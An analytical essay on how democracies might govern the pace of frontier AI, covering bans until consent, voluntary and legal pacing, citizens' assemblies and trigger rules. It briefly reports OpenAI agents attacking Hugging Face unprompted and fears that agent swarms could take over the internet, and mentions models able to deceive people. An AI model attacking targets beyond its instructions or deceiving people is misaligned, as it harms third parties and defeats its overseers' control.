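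The bills still need Republican votes. Even if every Democrat supports a bill, it will need four Republican senators to end debate under the Senate's usual rules. If Trump vetoes it, an override will need about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. At the pace implied by METR's figures, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about fourteenfold in those 18 months.

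But 18 months may also be too short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in a blueprint for federal rules, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. The EU allowed two years for its standards on high-risk systems and still had to postpone the duties for those systems. Congress could likewise have to choose between enforcing a rule that nobody knows how to meet and waiting while the models improve.

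### Catching up or always late

People who think democracy is catching up can point to shorter delays. EU duties for general-purpose models began 32 months after ChatGPT's release, whereas national safety standards for American cars came 43 years after Cincinnati's vote. *Congress moves at tech pace* makes a similar case about the FRONTIER Act, which went from draft to formal bill in seven weeks. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, argues in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) that "we still have time to shape it in return".

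Pessimists can reply that introducing a bill is easier than passing it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". By then, eleven other bills from the June draft had cleared a committee, but none had reached the House floor. AI also changes far more in 32 months than the car did, so policy may fall further behind even with a shorter delay. Many of the policy responses also followed a scandal, a lawsuit or an attack.

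I think the pessimists have the stronger case on binding rules, but the record does not support the claim that democracies are always late. The EU proposed rules for hiring software before most employers depended on it. It then had trouble writing standards and setting up authorities, which a faster parliament would not have solved. Rivalry was the obstacle in the weapons talks, and there was no decision for anyone to make about computer science enrolment.

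Five years is too short to establish a trend. Much of the American activity came after one alarming summer and one election, and interest could fade as it did after 1966. The effects of most of the important rules are also still unknown. A better comparison will be possible after December 2027, when EU employers must meet the high-risk rules for hiring software and employers in most American states will have no similar duty.

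## Proposals for deciding the AI transition in advance, tested against the evidence

By December 2026 no country had held a national vote on how fast frontier AI should advance or whether anyone should build superintelligence. Campaigners, companies and scholars had proposed several ways to settle such questions early. These include banning superintelligence until people consent to it, slowing development, convening a global citizens' assembly, and passing laws that take effect when job losses or AI capabilities reach a stated level.

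### Prohibition until consent

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a 30-word statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories ranged from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Such different people could agree partly because the statement does not specify how to measure buy-in or whose refusal would count.

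In the institute's own poll, about half of Americans either already supported developing superhuman AI or would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe, while 30 per cent wanted nobody ever to develop it. A government could reasonably conclude either that this was strong buy-in or that it wasn't. The choice of threshold can decide the result, as it did in British Columbia's referendum on its electoral system.

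Who votes also matters. People in Asia and Latin America are more excited about AI than Americans are, so a worldwide vote might approve what an American vote would reject. Only countries with frontier companies or data centres on their territory could enforce a refusal, so a no vote in Kenya would not force any laboratory to stop.

A ban of this kind can work within one country. In Britain, doctors could not offer mitochondrial donation until Parliament voted to allow it. A legislature could give itself the same power over superintelligence, and it would need to monitor only a handful of companies.

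But the doctors knew which procedure the law prohibited. AI companies improve their models in small steps, and nobody can say beforehand which training run will produce a model that outperforms people at nearly everything. Supporters of a ban can reply that the law could limit, for example, the computing power a company uses in training, which is as easy to measure as the age of an embryo. But researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the limit.

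The scientific condition can also look circular, since nobody can fully test a superintelligence before someone builds it. In the simple model of waiting, a delay is worthless if researchers learn nothing in the meantime. Amodei, who opposes a ban, has the best answer to this objection. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Current models can do both, so researchers can study what goes wrong before anyone builds stronger ones. That makes a delay useful, though scientists may still never agree.

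A prohibition that lasts until there is consent has no end date, and American companies lead Chinese ones by only months. The United States could start alone, but it would eventually need a treaty, which could take years to negotiate.

### Slowing the frontier

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. More than 1,300 people had signed it by late September, according to Landemore and Tang. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, which attacks the signatories, reports that they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

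Amodei's proposals became stronger during the year. In his June essay, he compared frontier models to airliners. He proposed that outside experts test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse, and that the government be able to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He did not yet ask companies to slow down.

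By September he did, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target nobody had told them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside every frontier company, having companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger and would also give society time to deliberate.

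In November Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead outlined a law that would, among other things, make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

#### How much time the measures would gain

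The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has a computer model of how AI research might speed up as AI does more of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the model to estimate what these measures would achieve. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used it to estimate how long such a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

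| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months later for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months later for office work | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

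The gains are small because research continues. During a waiting period, a company can still use its best existing model, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. During Anthropic's six-week delay, its researchers can keep improving the methods they will use in January.

Both sets of estimates come from one model, so they do not confirm each other, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. Lifland also thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of about three for a 60-day wait to gain the year Amodei wants.

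Delays this short also weaken the claim that pacing would give the public time to deliberate. A delay of 126 days is well under half the length of an average citizens' assembly, and a delay of two or three days would cover one of the assembly's weekends. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's approach to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

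People can deliberate without a delay, and a delay helps only if someone uses it for that purpose. Cambridge's council used its moratorium on gene splicing to have a citizens' board work out conditions for the research. Anthropic's delay is meant for work on security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend), and no public body has to reach a decision before January.

#### Whether companies should set the pace

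Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can fine them. Evaluators invited by a company have no such power. They may also hope to work at Anthropic, since it advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron.

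Anthropic's six-week delay is not binding, because the company can end it at any time. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start training, and only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough. The delay is probably genuine, since the company had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October share prospectus, and false statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties.

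Amodei replies that he wants all this to become law. His November outline would require every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, and would let the government block training as well as release. That answers Karpf's charge that Amodei relies on self-regulation, but not the further objection that the industry should not shape its own regulation. Congress can best address that objection by taking evidence from people who do not work in AI.

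A company that slows down alone also loses ground to its rivals. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, but this is weak evidence that investors were unworried about the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close.

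#### Washington, Beijing and the American lead

Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the September essay. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and that his adviser David Sacks told the laboratories they were free to slow down on their own. But Amodei had asked for the government's help because some agreements between competitors to slow down would be legally difficult without it. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly because the essay called for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips.

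The two governments went a little further later in September, when Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington and the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, still sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In *Foreign Affairs* in December, he proposed an international body to set AI standards, much as existing boards do for global finance. It could start sooner than a treaty, but experts and officials would make its decisions, so it would do little to secure public consent.

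Without an agreement, the American lead limits how far American companies can slow down. Amodei puts that lead at 6 to 12 months. Dossier's article argues that a pact with China could not be verified and so would slow only the United States. It compares such a pact to the Paris climate agreement, in which it says America promised immediate cuts while China let its emissions keep rising.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the assumption that Chinese AI would keep its speed if American AI slowed down. Chinese companies train on the output of American models and copy methods that American companies have already proved. They are about 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not do this. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would go six months without new American models to learn from.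 Direct limits on American research would reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

If this is right, the United States could slow its companies by law for several months without first reaching a deal. That would gain more time than any measure in the table, but perhaps still too little for the most worried researchers. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The AI Futures Project would therefore have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

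Pacing AI development is easier because there are few builders to control. Weak foreign competition helped Britain limit embryo research and Austria refuse nuclear power, but pacing AI lacks that advantage. The public has also not decided anything yet. The staff statement came from people who build AI, and elected representatives would first be able to reject pacing when they considered a law.

### A global citizens' assembly

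In their September essay, Landemore and Tang describe the AI race as a stag hunt and argue that a shared slowdown needs a witness whom all sides believe. They would give this role to a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the laboratories and national governments. Evaluators with access to the laboratories could do much of the checking. Landemore and Tang also expect a global slowdown to weaken American resistance to binding rules, because the main argument against such rules is the fear that China would win.

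A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had described how a worldwide deliberation could work. Participants would consider the broader question of what people want AI to do and what it should never do. The process would have three stages, each slower and more thorough than the last.

1. Chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people for their views, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" within months. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026.
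2. People from many countries would discuss and correct the draft in online groups, with AI systems as moderators.
3. Local and national assemblies would meet, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the draft. The United Nations would convene it.

If time ran out, the world would at least have the early draft. Landemore concedes that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that the models summarising their views are not neutral. She cites an Economist comparison of 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries, which found that some models were more secular or individualist than any of the countries surveyed.

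The final document would have about as much force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but campaigners and governments could cite it for decades. Landemore admits that many governments that signed the Universal Declaration violate it every day. Countries that stayed out of the new agreement might lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips.

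Moral pressure that builds over decades suits a declaration of rights better than a decision about pace. The assemblies that changed policy had a public authority that was obliged to respond or was already preparing a decision. A global assembly would have no such authority unless governments agreed to one first. In 2021, organisers chose 100 people by lot from around the world, including China and India, for a global assembly on climate change. The assembly presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, where negotiators had no duty to answer it.

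An assembly would also have difficulty acting as a witness, because members of the public cannot inspect a data centre. They would have to judge the evaluators' reports, much as the Cambridge board judged scientists who disagreed, and they could do that only if China let evaluators in. Chinese members would also need to be free to contradict their own government, and American officials might not believe they were. An assembly could make an inspection more credible to the public, but each government would probably trust its own intelligence agencies more than the assembly.

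#### Whether an assembly is democratic

*Can We Save Democracy?*, a review in The Nation of Landemore's book *Politics Without Politicians*, accuses her of trying to rescue democracy "by wringing the democracy out of it". Voters can't remove people chosen by lot the way they can remove politicians. This objection is strongest against the book's proposal to replace elected politicians altogether. It is weaker against an assembly that only makes recommendations, and the referendums in Landemore's AI plan would give everyone else a vote.

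The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for paying too much attention to temporary panels and too little to the lasting publics that shape what people do together. The history of the motor car supports this, since a panel that met for a few weekends would not have given pedestrians an organisation to match the car industry.

An early verdict could also do harm. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement*, describes a hypothetical world assembly on the environment in the early 1970s. Its members might have called air pollution urgent and climate change a problem for the distant future, and governments could have quoted them for decades. Landemore's plan reduces this danger because later stages can replace earlier results. Holding a new assembly on a fixed schedule, say every two years,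 would reduce it further.

#### An assembly with contracts behind it

A national body could have more force. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. The US government would then buy AI only from companies that had trained a model on one of the three.

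The 1976 rules on gene splicing relied on federal grants in much the same way. An AI company could ignore the council if it gave up federal contracts. The proposal could change how models behave towards users, but it would not limit how quickly companies build new models. A company could also adopt a constitution for its government model while training its other models differently.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

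A legislature that cannot predict how AI will develop can still pass trigger rules, which take effect only if AI develops in a particular way. These rules might provide income, require tests or limit development.

#### Income support

For workers, Amodei suggests policies that governments could phase in. Wage insurance would compensate people who have to take a lower-paying job, and tax incentives would reward employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments could pay people a long-term income, funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. He does not set thresholds for introducing these policies, but a legislature could. For example, wage insurance might begin in any region where the share of adults with a job fell by two percentage points in a year, and the long-term income might follow if the share had not recovered after three years.

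The United States already has a trigger rule that extends unemployment benefits without a new decision by Congress. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. Under a programme that Congress created in 1970, people can receive up to 13 more weeks when their state's insured unemployment rate is at least 5 per cent and at least 120 per cent of its average for the same period in the previous two years. That rate is roughly the share of covered workers who are claiming benefits.

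The second condition would be a problem if AI permanently reduced employment. For example, a state's unemployment rate might rise from 3 to 6 per cent and stay there.

| Year after the rise | Current rate | Average of the previous two years | Current rate as a share of that average | Extra benefits under this rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 200 per cent | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 133 per cent | Yes |
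| 3 | 6 | 6 | 100 per cent | No |

In the third year the extra benefits would stop, even though just as many people were out of work. A similar cutoff threatened after the 2008 financial crisis, and in December 2010 Congress let states compare their unemployment rates with those of three years earlier. Congress has also had to pass temporary benefits in most recessions since 1970. Automatic rules reduce the need for new decisions but don't remove it, and whoever writes one for AI should allow for job losses that last.

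#### Plans that nobody had to follow

Governments can also have a detailed plan and not use it. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for a pandemic. The White House had a 69-page playbook from 2016 that listed the questions officials should ask at each stage of an outbreak. When Covid-19 arrived, the administration did not use it, and an official said newer policies had replaced it. Britain's plan dated from 2011 and assumed the next pandemic would be influenza. The public inquiry found in 2024 that officials had virtually abandoned the plan immediately.

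Unemployment benefits worked better than the pandemic plans because the law states what measure triggers them, how much is paid and who must pay. The pandemic plans left ministers to decide whether to act, at the point when acting was most expensive. Britain's plan also prepared for the wrong disease, and a statutory trigger could fail in the same way. For example, if Congress linked income support to layoffs in particular occupations, the trigger would miss companies that stopped hiring instead.

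#### Testing duties and limits on development

Companies have experimented with their own trigger rules for AI capabilities. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes these "if-then commitments", in which a company promises certain safeguards if its models become capable of something dangerous. Karnofsky defends the vagueness of the early versions, arguing that mature research on AI's risks could take decades, so companies should try out rough rules and improve them, as they do with their products.

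This is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. But a company can correct a rule by weakening it, or choose a trigger it never expects to occur. Tech Trenches says Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same. A statute would prevent the company from choosing its own trigger.

Someone would still have to decide when a model had crossed the threshold. Statistical agencies have counted jobs for decades and have no stake in the result, but tests of dangerous capabilities are new, and both the developer and its critics have reasons to dispute them. Amodei wants the government to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but expects its judgements to be contested, because the science of assessing AI risk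 is immature. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector could measure without deciding how dangerous a model was.

Rival countries could also agree on triggers. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not depend on the two governments trusting each other. Each might accept an emergency brake more readily than an immediate slowdown. The new hotline could carry the first reports of an incident, but a government that feared losing the race would be tempted not to report one. The pact would therefore need inspectors who could report warning signs themselves.

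Citizens could help write trigger rules. Another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, suggests that an assembly could meet before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do, and review afterwards whether they had kept to them. This would be a narrower task than deciding what AI is for. Members would say how large a loss of jobs should make the government act and what it should then do, without needing to predict when AI will displace accountants.

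Legislators can repeal a trigger rule, and industry would lobby them to do so as the threshold came closer. This is a weakness, but repeal would require a public vote, whereas a plan can lapse without one, as the automation commission's did.

### Speed, legitimacy, force and correction

The times in the table for laws and treaties come from earlier examples, such as Australia's age limit for social media and the EU's AI Act.

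| Proposal | Speed | Legitimacy | Binding force | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence until consent | One to four years for a national law, two to five for a treaty | Potentially high, but depends on who votes and what share must agree | Strong in countries that adopt it | A vote can lift it, but people may be slow to notice that it is out of date |
| Voluntary pacing | Days | Low, because executives decide | None | Very easy, including for a company that wants to stop |
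| Pacing by national law | One to four years | Elected representatives decide | Strong at home | Fairly easy if an agency can change the waiting period |
| Global citizens' assembly | Months for a first draft, a year or more for the full process | Broad membership, but no voter can remove the members | Mainly reputation | Easy if a new assembly meets regularly |
| Citizens' council backed by federal contracts | More than a year, including training | Chosen by lot, but from one country | Only for companies that want the contracts | A new council can revise the choice every two years |
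| Trigger rules in national law | One to four years to pass, then almost immediate | Elected representatives decide in advance | Strong, but only for events they anticipated | Easy before the trigger, harder during a crisis |

A mistaken ban can do harm, just as a mistaken release can, and the American ban on trials of strep A vaccines probably did. But Congress could lift a ban on superintelligence within weeks if it wanted to, while it might have no way to undo a loss of control over AI. This is a reason to err towards delay when the possible harm is irreversible. It is a much weaker reason to delay something like software that helps a town plan its bus routes.

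Several of the proposals would work better together. A national citizens' assembly could spend 2027 choosing thresholds for job losses and dangerous capabilities while Congress drafted a law to enforce them. If Congress then moved as fast as Australia's parliament did on social media, the law could take effect in early 2028. Until then, the pace would depend on the companies' choices, and the measures Anthropic has adopted so far would give the public a few extra weeks at most.
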